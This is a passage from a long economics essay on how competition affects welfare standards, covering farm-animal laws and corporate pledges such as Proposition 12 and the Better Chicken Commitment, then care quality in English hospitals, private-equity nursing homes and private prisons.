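California tried a production rule before it adopted sales rules. In 2008 its voters approved a requirement that farms in the state give hens more space. Egg producers feared that eggs from cheaper farms in other states would replace theirs, so in 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all whole eggs sold in California. Both rules took effect in 2015.

Egg production in California still fell. Mullally and Lusk estimated in 2018 that by the middle of 2016 output was about 35% lower than it would have been without the rules, and that eggs from other states filled the gap. The hens that laid those eggs also had to have the extra space, so the movement of production weakened the policy much less than it would have under a production rule. The rules raised egg prices by 33% at first, but by only 9% in the last six months of the study. Another study, which Ferguson and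 colleagues summarize, found that supply to the state became concentrated in fewer firms.

Proposition 12, which California's voters approved in 2018, is stricter. It requires cage-free housing for hens whose eggs are sold in the state. It also bans the sale of whole cuts of pork from the offspring of sows kept with less than 24 square feet of floor space each. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and the state produces almost none of it, so nearly all the pig farms affected are in other states.

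The National Pork Producers Council, a trade association, argued that a California law unconstitutionally regulated business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against it 5–4. The producers had conceded that the law treated farms inside and outside California alike, and no justice accepted that a state law is automatically invalid because it affects farms elsewhere. The four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the law burdened trade too heavily.

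Hawkins, Arita and Meyer, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated in 2024 that the law had raised the price of the pork cuts it covered by about 20% in California, and the price of pork loin by about 41%. The producers had claimed that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2%. Pigs make up about a third of the cost of retail pork, so this increase would add about 3% to shop prices if it were spread over the whole animal.

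Part of the difference may come from how the law works. Giving a sow more room adds to the cost of raising the whole pig, but sausages and other processed products are exempt, so the extra cost may fall entirely on the covered cuts. Packers also have to keep compliant pork separate. Few farms complied when enforcement began, which would push prices up until more of them converted. If pork follows the same course as eggs, the early figures overstate the lasting cost.

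After losing in court, the pork producers asked Congress to stop states from imposing such standards on farms in other states. In December 2026, campaigners against the measure reported that the Farm Bill, a large package of farm legislation, did not include it. Congress could still include it in a later bill.

### Why some of these laws last

The laws that have survived gave farmers years of notice. British farmers had most of the 1990s to replace their stalls, and the EU's egg producers had more than 12 years to replace barren cages. Barns last for decades, so a long transition lets many farmers comply when they would have had to rebuild anyway, but it also keeps animals in cages for longer.

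Rules on stalls and pen sizes are also easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a sow is in a stall and can measure a pen. By contrast, the EU's ban on routine tail docking, in force since 2003, lets farmers dock tails where they judge it necessary. Ferguson and colleagues count only Sweden and Finland as fully compliant.

The cage ban and Proposition 12 cover most or all of the farms that compete for the same customers. Sweden and Britain kept their laws for decades without this advantage, so it isn't essential. Public support helped in Sweden, where Liljenstolpe's surveys found that shoppers were willing to pay more for most of the welfare improvements she asked about, although people often overstate what they would pay. The shrinking herds may also have helped, since a smaller industry has fewer farmers to lobby against the law, but they also meant that the laws protected fewer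 and fewer animals.

Once farmers have paid for larger pens, some have a reason to defend the rule, because they would lose money if rivals could go back to crates. Public money can win over others before they rebuild. Ferguson and colleagues suggest subsidizing group housing to limit the loss of exports. *Phasing out cages in the laying hen sector*, from the European environmental policy institute IEEP, examines how EU farm subsidies for 2028–34 could help pay for the move out of cages.

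### Small costs and thin margins

In the leaked draft, the Commission estimates that the new rules would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. Shoppers would pay about 0.53% more. This may seem too small a cost to hold up a law for years.

But farmers compare the cost with their margin, not with the price in the shop. Suppose a farm has 100,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, and it makes a profit of 1 cent an egg, or €300,000 a year. If the farm could not raise its price, the 0.2 cents an egg for giving up cages would take €60,000, a fifth of its profit.

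The cost may also fall on a minority of farms. If the 0.2 cents is an average over all EU eggs, including those from hens that are already cage-free, farms that still use cages would pay almost 0.6 cents an egg, more than half of this farm's profit. Andersson wrote in 2011 that producers' cost advantages over foreign rivals are often so slim that even a small added cost can be critical.

As in the chicken example, farms can pass the cost on to shoppers only if the rule covers imports too. But a farmer has to borrow for a new barn years before learning whether the final rule will cover imports and whether customs officers will enforce it. A cage farmer who expects to lose half his profit also has a strong incentive to call his representative, while shoppers have little reason to follow the matter over a fraction of a cent.

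## Voluntary pledges, labels and industry agreements

Campaigners who can't get a law passed often ask companies to follow the same rule voluntarily. A restaurant chain that promises to buy only cage-free eggs imposes something like a sales rule on itself, but no inspector enforces it, and the chain's rivals may not have made the same promise.

### Why a pledge is hard to keep

In a made-up example, two restaurant chains, A and B, each make a profit of £10 million a year. Both have promised to switch to chicken from better farms, which would cost each £4 million a year. Diners approve, and their extra custom is worth £6 million for each chain that switches. But diners know only how restaurants behave on average, as in Baland and Ferroni's model, so the two chains share this gain equally. If only one chain switches, the other undercuts it and takes customers worth £1 million in profit.

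| Annual profit, £ million | B keeps its pledge | B drops its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its pledge | A 12, B 12 | A 8, B 14 |
| A drops its pledge | A 14, B 8 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A earns £2 million more by dropping its pledge, and the same is true for B. So both drop their pledges and earn £10 million each, although they would earn £12 million each if both kept them.

A label that diners trusted could reverse this. Each chain would then get the whole £6 million from its own switch and would earn £1 million more by keeping its pledge than by dropping it. The same would happen without a label if the switch cost £1 million instead of £4 million. Campaigners could also hold both chains to their pledges by shaming any chain that quit, if the bad publicity cost it more than £2 million.

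If diners did not reward switching at all, both chains would do best if neither switched. They would then gain nothing from an agreement to keep the pledge, and might well want to drop it together.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

Animal welfare groups have been asking food companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment for about a decade. In the UK version, a company promises that by 2026 all its chicken, including frozen and processed meat, will meet these terms:

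- The birds belong to slower-growing breeds from an approved list, or to others that pass a welfare assessment designed by the RSPCA, a British animal charity.
- Barns hold at most 30 kg of birds per square meter, or about 13 birds of 2.3 kg.
- The birds have natural light, perches and things to peck at, and no cages.
- Slaughterhouses stun the birds with gas, or electrically without first hanging them upside down.
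- Outside auditors check compliance, and the company reports its progress every year.

Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* summarizes Wageningen University researchers' estimates of the commitment's cost in six European countries. Production costs rose by an average of 18.5% on the farm and 19% after processing. The slower-growing birds needed 14% more feed per kilogram gained, and each barn held fewer of them.

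Companies made much more progress on space than on breed. Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, assessed 107 of the most influential European signatories in 2025, and 76 reported figures. Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025* reports that 36 of these had moved less than 10% of their chicken to slower-growing breeds, including 17 that had moved none. KFC in the UK and Ireland had reached 0.7%. But average progress on stocking density in the UK rose from 38% to 68% in a year. The supermarket Waitrose went from 14% to 100% slower-growing breeds in the same year, so a large company could switch quickly if it chose to.

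### Eight companies leave together

On 19 February 2026, eight companies that own or franchise 18 British restaurant brands, including KFC, Burger King, Nando's and Wagamama, withdrew from the pledge. They set up a replacement, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which does not require them to change breeds.

They objected mainly to the breed rule. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* cites estimates that slower-growing birds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas and need 34.5% more water, and that switching to them across Europe could cut chicken production by up to 44%. UKHospitality also said that bird flu had reduced supply while demand was at a record high, and that local planners often reject the larger farms needed to maintain output.

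The 44% figure is a poor guide to what the breed rule would do in Britain. In the Wageningen researchers' Dutch example, a barn that changed both breed and density would raise about 38% fewer birds a year, mostly because the birds would get more space. Most British chickens already have that space. A farm already at 30 kg per square meter would lose only about 12% of its output by changing breed, because each flock would take a week longer to raise.

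The estimate for emissions also looks high. *Sustaining Suffering*, by the campaign group The Humane League UK, puts the increase at 11%. The Wageningen study found increases of 6% on the farm and 11% after processing, although it measured emissions only for the Netherlands and left out ammonia. Emissions would therefore rise, but probably by less than half as much as the companies cited. The Humane League UK also pointed out that seven of the eight companies had announced plans to expand within the past year.

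UKHospitality spoke of keeping chicken affordable but gave no cost estimate. Campaigners quoted in Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge* said the decision was "about money and nothing else". The Humane League UK estimated that ending the use of fast-growing breeds would cost the average shopper 46 pence a week. That may be little for a household, but a chain that sells little besides chicken would have to raise its prices or accept a lower margin.

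Leaving on the same day made sense for the eight companies because they could share the protests that a chain quitting alone would have drawn. It also meant that none of them had to worry about the other seven winning customers by keeping the promise. In an open letter, the RSPCA, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League UK asked the companies to rejoin and use the deadline extensions on offer. The Grocer reported that UKHospitality declined to comment.

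The US National Restaurant Association's *Better Chicken Commitment presents unreachable goal for many restaurants* (2023) had already predicted that very few of the restaurant companies that signed the commitment would meet their deadlines, citing the pandemic, the cost and a lack of suitable birds.

The pledge still seems to have changed British chicken farming. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, compare conditions before and after the campaign:

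| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |
| Most common stocking density | 38 kg/m² (about 95% of production) | 30 kg/m² (about 80% of production) |
| Natural light and enrichment | Few birds | About 95% of birds |
| Chickens killed per year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

They work for The Humane League UK, which has an interest in showing results. UKHospitality puts the share of slower-growing breeds at only 5%, but it reports a widespread move to a stocking density of 30 kg per square meter. British companies improved the barns but mostly kept fast-growing breeds, whose rapid growth causes leg and heart problems.

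### Why companies kept more of their egg pledges

Companies have kept their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens far more often than their Better Chicken pledges. By February 2026, they had fulfilled 64% of the world's cage-free pledges with deadlines of 2025 or earlier, compared with 6% of Better Chicken pledges, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. Most Better Chicken pledges fall due in 2026, so the 6% covers only those with earlier deadlines.

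The fulfillment rate for cage-free egg pledges was recently much higher, at 92% for pledges due by 2024 (Sarfas 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The rate for pledges due in 2025 must therefore be below the combined 64%. Both rates count companies rather than eggs, so a small café chain counts as much as Kroger, a huge American grocer that missed its 2025 deadline (Humane World for Animals, *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*).

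Between 2015 and 2017, over 300 US food companies made cage-free pledges covering more than 240 million hens, according to Bollard (2019). One researcher estimated that 75% of the country's hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 to supply all such pledges. The actual share rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, well short of that estimate.

Going cage-free doesn't seem much cheaper per unit than meeting the Better Chicken Commitment. American egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at 8% to 19% or more, and estimates for the Better Chicken Commitment range from 6% to 22%. But eggs are a minor ingredient for many of the companies that made cage-free pledges. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Hershey and Campbell's among those that finished the switch, and neither depends on eggs as KFC depends on chicken. A small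 egg bill isn't enough to ensure that a company keeps its pledge, though, since the article also lists Flowers Foods, a baker, among those that removed theirs.

Cost also doesn't fully explain why British companies gave chickens more room but didn't switch to a different breed. Feed is about two-thirds of the cost, so the 14% more feed the different breed needs raises the total cost by roughly 9%, about half of the increase the Wageningen researchers found. Much of the other half comes from the extra space, which many companies paid for.

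Cage-free campaigners had to persuade more companies than campaigners for the chicken pledge did. They have won more than 2,500 pledges worldwide, while about 410 companies have signed the chicken pledge in Europe. Within one country, however, having a few large buyers may help a standard spread. After Sainsbury's limited stocking density to 30 kg per square meter in 2023, seven other British supermarkets followed, so eight of the twelve largest now apply the limit to all their fresh chicken.

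**Monitoring.** An egg pledge is easy to check because a company either buys eggs from caged hens or it doesn't. The chicken pledge has many more terms. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates report that some companies didn't know where their chicken came from, and regret starting so late to hold companies to account. Of the companies with chicken deadlines up to 2025, 76% have published nothing about their progress. Some may have published nothing because they were already failing to meet the pledge, in which case the lack of reporting didn't cause the failure.

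The EU's ban on barren cages and restrictions in ten American states gave farmers a reason to build cage-free barns with or without pledges from restaurants. But pledges seem to have an effect of their own. A study of 44 countries over 13 years found that, after allowing for legislation, each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. The study can't rule out that companies made pledges where they expected farms to change anyway.

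Multinational companies provide another test because the same brand operates under different laws. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels met its cage-free pledge in 2025 and that none in Greater China did, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 have not delivered.

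Marriott bought 59% cage-free eggs, by value, for the hotels it manages in Greater China, compared with 91% in the US. Laws can't be the whole reason for the gap, because most American states have no cage ban. Local supply and the risk of protest at home probably explain much of the rest. Having a global reputation didn't make these companies keep their cage-free promise everywhere.

### What shoppers know and what they would pay

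EU law has required egg producers to state how they keep their hens since 2004, so shoppers who dislike cages can avoid eggs from caged hens. No such rule covers chicken meat, and its voluntary labels confuse people. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Chicken Industry Welfare Washing*, 74% of people understood none of the five logos they were asked about on chicken in British supermarkets, and fewer than 1% could match each logo to its standards.

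In another British survey, reported by Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, 83% of 754 people said chicken welfare was important when deciding what to buy. But the campaigners estimate that at most 17% try to avoid fast-growing breeds, and think even that figure is an overestimate. Many shoppers seem to assume that any chicken on the shelf comes from a decent farm, so a company that pays for higher-welfare birds earns little extra from them.

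Clearer labels would help only as far as people are willing to pay. An American study divided egg buyers into three groups:

| Share of buyers | Extra they would pay for a dozen cage-free eggs |
|---|---|
| 55% | Nothing |
| 26% | $2.51 |
| 19% | $3.74 |

If these buyers did as they said, a perfect label would move fewer than half of them to cage-free eggs. A supermarket's pledge to sell only cage-free eggs also covers the hens that lay for the other 55%, but a supermarket that keeps the pledge risks losing those customers to a cheaper shop. The National Chicken Council opposes the chicken pledge partly for this reason, and argues that slower-growing chicken should be one of several options for shoppers.

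### The Chicken of Tomorrow

If every supermarket stopped selling ordinary chicken at the same time, none could use it to undercut the others. Dutch supermarkets, meat processors and farmers tried this in 2013 with an agreement called the Chicken of Tomorrow. They planned to replace ordinary chicken in supermarkets by 2020 with a somewhat slower-growing bird that had slightly more room.

In January 2015 the Dutch competition authority found that the plan broke competition law. EU and Dutch law ban agreements that restrict competition unless they bring real benefits, give consumers a fair share of those benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place.

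The plan failed the part of the test that requires a benefit to consumers. The authority's survey suggested that shoppers valued the improvements at about €0.82 per kilogram of chicken, while the agreement would have cost them €1.46. Under this test, a chicken's comfort counts only as much as shoppers will pay for it. The same improvements would have passed that part of the test if shoppers had valued them at €2.

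From 2016 the supermarkets then separately replaced conventional fresh chicken with birds raised to their own standards. When the competition authority looked again in 2020, it found that the supermarkets' chickens already lived better than the forbidden agreement would have required. In 2021 the supermarkets each decided to move all their fresh chicken to the one-star level of Beter Leven, the Dutch animal protection society's label, during 2023, according to *Welfare, environmental impact and economy of broiler chicken production*.

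Vissers and other economists calculated that the new retail standard left producers, retailers and consumers no worse off and raised social welfare by about €300 million. Their calculation includes harms from meat production that buyers don't pay for, which the authority left out when it compared prices with benefits to shoppers.

The Dutch supermarkets had advantages that many companies making pledges lack. There were only a few large chains, and campaigners had given fast-growing chicken a memorable name, *plofkip* ("exploding chicken"), so a chain that kept selling it would have stood out. Each chain had presumably also learned from the talks about the failed agreement roughly what the others would accept.

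The change covers only fresh chicken sold in supermarkets. Dutch farms still raised fast-growing flocks in 2024, when the Wageningen researchers compared antibiotic use in those flocks with use in slower-growing ones.

### Germany's levy on meat

German retailers shared the cost of better animal welfare without banning cheap meat. Under Initiative Tierwohl, which began in 2015, participating supermarkets paid 4 cents, and later 6.25 cents, into a fund for each kilogram of pork and poultry they sold. The fund paid farmers who met extra standards, such as giving pigs 10% more space than the law required.

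A supermarket owed the levy on all the pork and poultry it sold, so it couldn't save money by buying from farms outside the scheme. Farmers knew who would pay for the extra space before they provided it. Many pig farmers had to wait at the start because more applied than the fund could afford. This suggests many farmers were willing to improve conditions once someone covered their costs. But a few cents per kilogram can pay only for modest improvements, not a change of breed.

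The German competition authority tolerated the scheme at first, but as the scheme matured, the authority objected to uniform payments. A fixed premium for farmers fixes part of the price of meat and leaves slaughterhouses and retailers less room to compete. In 2023 the organizers agreed to replace the compulsory premium for pig farmers with a recommended one. That restored some competition but also let buyers save money by paying farmers less for the same care.

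### What EU competition rules now allow

Since December 2021, EU farm law has exempted some animal welfare agreements from the ban on agreements that restrict competition. The agreement must set a standard higher than the law requires, and any restriction on competition must be indispensable to achieving it. Farmers must be party to the agreement, but they may make it with each other or with processors and supermarkets. They don't have to show that consumers gain, the condition the Chicken of Tomorrow agreement failed to meet. The European Commission published guidelines on the exemption in December 2023.

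Supermarkets or restaurants that make an agreement without farmers still fall under the general rules. The Commission revised its guidelines on those rules in June 2023 and listed animal welfare among the goals that may justify cooperation. Companies can now adopt a common standard with little legal risk if it is open and voluntary, leaves each of them free to do better and meets a few other conditions. For example, if the participants together hold more than 20% of the market, the standard must not raise prices significantly. This condition is a problem for a standard on slower-growing chicken, which costs about 19% more to produce, because most of the market would probably have to join before competitors stopped undercutting the participants.

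The Chicken of Tomorrow would have a better chance today because farmers were part of it. Its supporters would still have to show that supermarkets needed an agreement to stop selling ordinary chicken, but the Dutch chains later stopped without one. An industry whose members had made separate pledges and broken them would have a stronger case, because the broken pledges would be evidence that an agreement was necessary.

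## Competition in care homes, hospitals and prisons

Unlike farm animals, people in care homes, hospitals and prisons have legal rights, and many have relatives who can complain and vote. Governments also pay for much of this care, so officials can influence what providers compete on. English hospitals show how much the basis of competition matters, because they have competed under two sets of rules since 1991, first mainly on price and later at fixed prices.

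### Hospitals that competed on price

In 1991 the British government split the National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients for free, into buyers and sellers. Health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy hospital care, and public hospitals had to win contracts from them. According to *Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018), these contracts specified prices and volumes but generally no aspect of quality except waiting times. Buyers also had no figures for comparing hospitals' quality.

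Economists later used deaths after heart attacks to measure quality of care, which the buyers couldn't see. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004), in *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, found slightly higher death rates between 1995 and 1998 at hospitals that faced more competition. But hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, which differ from the countryside in other ways that could affect death rates.

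Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, dealt with this by using changes in policy. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. If competition affected quality, then quality should have changed more over those years at hospitals with several rivals within 30 minutes' drive than at isolated ones. Propper and colleagues again found that competition was associated with more deaths from heart attacks, although it also shortened waiting times.

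The pattern seen on farms also appeared among people with rights and votes. Hospitals under competitive pressure improved what buyers could check and seem to have saved on the rest.

### Why a fixed price changes the result

Suppose instead that the government pays a fixed price p for each patient. Basic treatment costs c, and the hospital spends k more on quality, so it earns p − c − k per patient. Spending less on quality raises this margin but drives some patients away. Let ε be the percentage by which patient numbers rise when k rises by 1%. A hospital that cares only about profit then spends

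k = (p − c) × ε/(1 + ε)

This is a rearranged version of a model by the economist Martin Gaynor, which *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) uses to study American hospital mergers.

The hospital can't attract patients by charging less, so it can only attract them with better care. With a price of £1,000 and a basic cost of £800, it spends almost nothing on quality if patients have nowhere else to go, because ε is then close to zero. It spends £100 per patient if ε is 1, and £150 if nearby rivals raise ε to 3.

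The formula also shows how competition can lower quality when hospitals set their own prices and buyers can't judge the care. Rivals push p down toward c, which leaves less money for quality, and ε stays near zero because better care attracts almost no extra patients.

A fixed price can still be too low. At £880 the hospital with an ε of 3 would spend only £60 on quality. Below £800 it would lose money on every patient, and a reputation for good care would increase its losses.

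### English hospitals after 2006

From 2006, NHS patients who needed planned treatment could choose from at least four hospitals, and from 2008 they could choose any qualified provider. The hospital received a national price for each treatment, based on average costs.

In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals in more and less competitive areas before and after this reform. Death rates fell more in the competitive areas. Patients there also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) also reports that heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas after the reform.

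The two periods differ in more than the pricing rule. After 2006 patients had a formal right to choose, hospitals published more data on quality, and well-run hospitals could keep their surpluses. Any of these changes might have helped, but Propper considers price regulation the key factor. American research offers some support. Competition there has generally improved quality where the government sets the price, but has had less consistent effects where the market does.

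In 2011 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, said he was considering deregulating NHS prices. Propper met him and presented her findings to the Treasury and the Department of Health. According to the University of Bristol's *Focusing healthcare competition on quality not price*, officials say her research had a major influence on the decisions that followed. Bevan and Skellern (2011) reviewed the evidence from both periods in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* and questioned whether it justified the government's plans to extend competition.

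One weakness of the research is its reliance on heart attack patients. They rarely choose their hospital, so researchers have to assume that a hospital which treats them well also treats well the patients it competes for. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found only a weak correlation between the quality of the two kinds of care. They therefore studied three planned operations, counting how many patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days.

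| Operation | Emergency readmissions before the reform | Effect of the reform at a hospital with an average number of rivals, compared with one that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 5.72% | +0.57 percentage points |
| Knee replacement | 1.9% | +0.30 percentage points |
| Heart bypass | – | No effect found |

Hospitals with more rivals also made hip and knee patients wait longer and sent them home sooner. Moscelli and colleagues think the fixed price explains the difference, because they roughly estimate that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee patients than on heart bypass patients.

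Suppose a hospital loses £500 on every hip replacement, and better aftercare would attract 10 more patients a year. The hospital would lose another £5,000 a year. Staff who want to do their job well might accept that loss. If the reform lets patients move more freely, the same aftercare might attract 40 more patients and increase the loss to £20,000. Competition then discourages good care even at a hospital that isn't trying to make a profit.

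Moscelli and colleagues found, as earlier work on emergencies had, that the reform reduced deaths from heart attacks and broken hips, perhaps because doctors shifted their attention from planned operations to emergencies. They also cite a 2016 American study by Colla and others, in which competition made no difference to readmissions after hip and knee replacements and lowered the quality of care for people with dementia, who are among the least able to compare hospitals.

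### Private equity in nursing homes

American nursing homes can't compete much on price either. Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, pay set daily rates that make up about 75% of the average home's revenue. But nursing-home patients have more trouble judging quality than a family doctor who refers people to the same few hospitals every year, and they tend to go to the nearest home.

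Private-equity firms have bought many of these homes. They typically buy a company mostly with borrowed money, make the company responsible for the debt, and aim to sell it within three to seven years. The private-equity firm's managers keep about 20% of the gain, so they have a much stronger reason to raise profits quickly than an owner who plans to keep the company.

The best-known purchase was HCR ManorCare, then the country's largest nursing-home chain. The Carlyle Group bought it in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of which was borrowed. Residents' rights and votes had some effect, since the deal led to union protests, congressional investigations and inquiries by state regulators, but it still went ahead. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain then had to rent them. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care got worse after the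 sale. In 2018 the chain could no longer pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, looked for such effects nationwide. They used records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who had short stays in for-profit homes, usually to recover after hospital treatment. Private-equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes in 128 deals. About one patient in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

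In a simple comparison of each home before and after its sale, the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, so the rate should have fallen. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared how far each patient lived from the nearest private-equity home and from the nearest other home. Of the patients who lived relatively close to a private-equity home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of those who lived farther away. The two groups were almost identical in age and health. If distance affects survival only through the choice of home, any extra deaths in the first group must be due to the homes.

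By this method, going to a private-equity home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11%. That implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The estimate applies most directly to people who chose a home because it was close. A further calculation, which needs stronger assumptions, gave a similar figure for the average patient. A minority may have done slightly better in private-equity homes.

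The changes in staffing resembled what happened in the 1990s hospitals. Nursing assistants, who wash patients, help them move and keep the place clean, provided 3% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses, whom regulators watch closely, provided about 10% more. Deaths rose by a larger percentage among patients who had been in fairly good health than among sicker ones. The healthier patients depended more on attentive staff than on medical treatment.

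But the fall in staffing seems too small to explain the deaths. From earlier research, Gupta and colleagues calculate that a fall that size would raise the death rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, an eighth of the increase they found. Either the homes also cut care that staffing records don't show, or the estimate of 2 points is too high.

The amount billed to Medicare per stay rose by 8%, even though the homes provided less care. The homes' reported profits didn't change, but their interest payments more than tripled and they paid more in rent and management fees. The owners could therefore earn a good return from homes that looked barely profitable.

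### Competition or ownership?

Other studies of private equity are less negative. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method in Ohio and found little evidence that care got worse for long-stay residents, but they didn't examine deaths. Two early studies of the pandemic found that private-equity homes did as well as other homes or better. The literature is also small. For *Care or Profit?* (2025), Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues searched five databases and found only 12 studies that met their criteria.

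*Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) may explain why the results differ. The study compared 1,455 homes bought by private-equity firms with similar homes the firms didn't buy, and counted each home's competitors within about 10 kilometers. In the most competitive areas, the new owners spent $2.08 more on nursing staff per patient per day. In less competitive areas, they also hired more registered nurses, but cut other nursing staff enough to offset the full cost.

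The difference remained in comparisons limited to homes from the same deal. The same owner, with the same business plan, therefore treated patients differently depending on whether they could easily go elsewhere.

A second test came in December 2008, when the government began rating every nursing home from one to five stars. Homes with one star typically lost 8% of their market share, and those with five gained over 6%. The typical private-equity home responded by raising its annual spending on staff by about $45,000 more than comparable homes did. It also cut licensed practical nurses, who rank between registered nurses and assistants. In the ratings, an hour of their work counted the same as an hour of a cheaper assistant's.

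These owners may simply have been quicker to pursue higher star ratings. But their homes also improved more on health inspections and on measures such as bedsores, so patients probably gained something. Gupta and colleagues found that ratings fell after private-equity purchases, which seems to conflict with this improvement. Their ratings data start in 2009, so their result must come from later purchases, and the two studies may describe different homes.

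Ownership seems to determine how hard a home pursues profit, while competition and public information determine whether better care is profitable. Neither explains the results alone. Gandhi and colleagues found that the most profit-minded owners provided more care where they had more rivals, which goes against a simple reading of the farm record. However, they measured staffing, partly from the homes' own reports, and nobody has yet shown that deaths follow the same pattern.

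Researchers have more recently studied who owns the buildings. Unruh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *REIT Investment in US Skilled Nursing Facilities and the Quality and Cost*, note that investment by real estate investment trusts (REITs) has been associated with fewer registered nurses and worse inspection results.

### Homes without shareholders

Gupta and colleagues studied only for-profit homes. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why some services attract nonprofit providers. A nonprofit can make a surplus, but it has to keep the money or spend it on its purpose rather than distribute it to owners or managers.

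This matters most when the person who pays can't observe what the recipient gets. Hansmann's example is a donor who pays a charity to feed someone overseas. A for-profit firm could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money, and the donor would never know. The managers of a nonprofit gain much less by doing this, so donors trust them more. A daughter who pays for the care of a father with dementia is in a similar position to the donor, and so is a government that pays for the care of thousands of people its officials never meet.

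The rule weakens the motive to cut care but doesn't create a motive to provide it well. Nonprofit managers can still be lazy or pay themselves generously. They also have to cover their costs, so Dewatripont and Tirole's warning that a for-profit entrant can push its nonprofit rivals to lower their standards applies here too.

Comparisons tend to favor nonprofit homes over for-profit ones. Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in 2009. In 40 of them, all the significant differences favored nonprofits, and in three, all favored for-profit homes. But nonprofits may attract healthier or richer residents, whose families would have found them a decent home anyway.

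Grabowski and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with the distance method that Gupta and colleagues later used. Patients in nonprofit homes were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and they improved more in mobility, pain and daily functioning. So the advantage doesn't come only from having easier residents. But these were short-stay patients, who can often describe how staff treated them. Hansmann's explanation fits long-stay residents with dementia better, and the evidence on those residents is weaker.

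A national Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, adjusted for residents' health and social circumstances but could not rule out that other differences between them affected the results. Residents of both for-profit and nonprofit homes went to hospital more often than those in government homes. In some regions, death rates were higher in for-profit and government homes than in nonprofit ones. Nonprofit homes therefore did not do better on every measure, and a government home may do as well or better.

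*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that death and readmission rates were also higher in for-profit hospitals, after adjusting for patients' risk. Lower nurse staffing accounted for part of the difference.

Nonprofit homes may also help residents of other homes. Grabowski and Hirth found in 2003 that a larger share of nonprofit homes in an area improved the quality of the for-profit homes there. That is the opposite of Dewatripont and Tirole's warning. One possible reason is that families who can't judge quality choose a nonprofit to be safe, so for-profit homes have to satisfy the better-informed customers who remain.

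### Private prisons

Prison companies compete for government contracts, not for prisoners. These contracts usually pay a daily rate per prisoner. Mississippi required private prisons to cost at least 10% less than public ones, so bidders had to put price first.

*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Anita Mukherjee, 2021) compares similar prisoners in public and private prisons in Mississippi. The comparison was possible because the state moved people into private prisons when new space opened, so similar prisoners could go to different prisons depending on when they needed a place. Those in private prisons served about 90 days longer and were no less likely to reoffend. The extra days cost the state about half of what it saved by using contractors.

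Prisoners in private prisons were also more likely to receive conduct violations, which can delay release. Guards may have reported more violations because the company earned money from each extra day. Or cheaper prisons may have had fewer or less experienced guards and more actual misconduct. Hart and colleagues' contracting model predicts the staffing problem, since a contractor saves money on staff and doesn't bear all the consequences of the violence. Over-reporting would be a simpler failure, in which the contract pays the company more for keeping prisoners longer.

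In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general compared 14 private federal prisons with 14 public ones. The private prisons had more assaults on both prisoners and staff, and found eight times as many smuggled phones. The public ones had more positive drug tests and more reports of sexual misconduct. The private prisons mostly held foreign citizens, and the inspector general couldn't fully adjust for such differences between the prisoners.

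Research on young offenders separates the effect of the profit motive from that of private management. In 2005, Bayer and Pozen compared for-profit, nonprofit and public institutions in Florida, controlling for each person's criminal history and home area. Young people from for-profit institutions reoffended more than those from nonprofit or public ones. For-profit institutions charged the state a lower daily rate than nonprofits, so a state comparing only rates would have chosen them, but the cost of locking people up again cancelled the saving.

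### When more rivals led to better care

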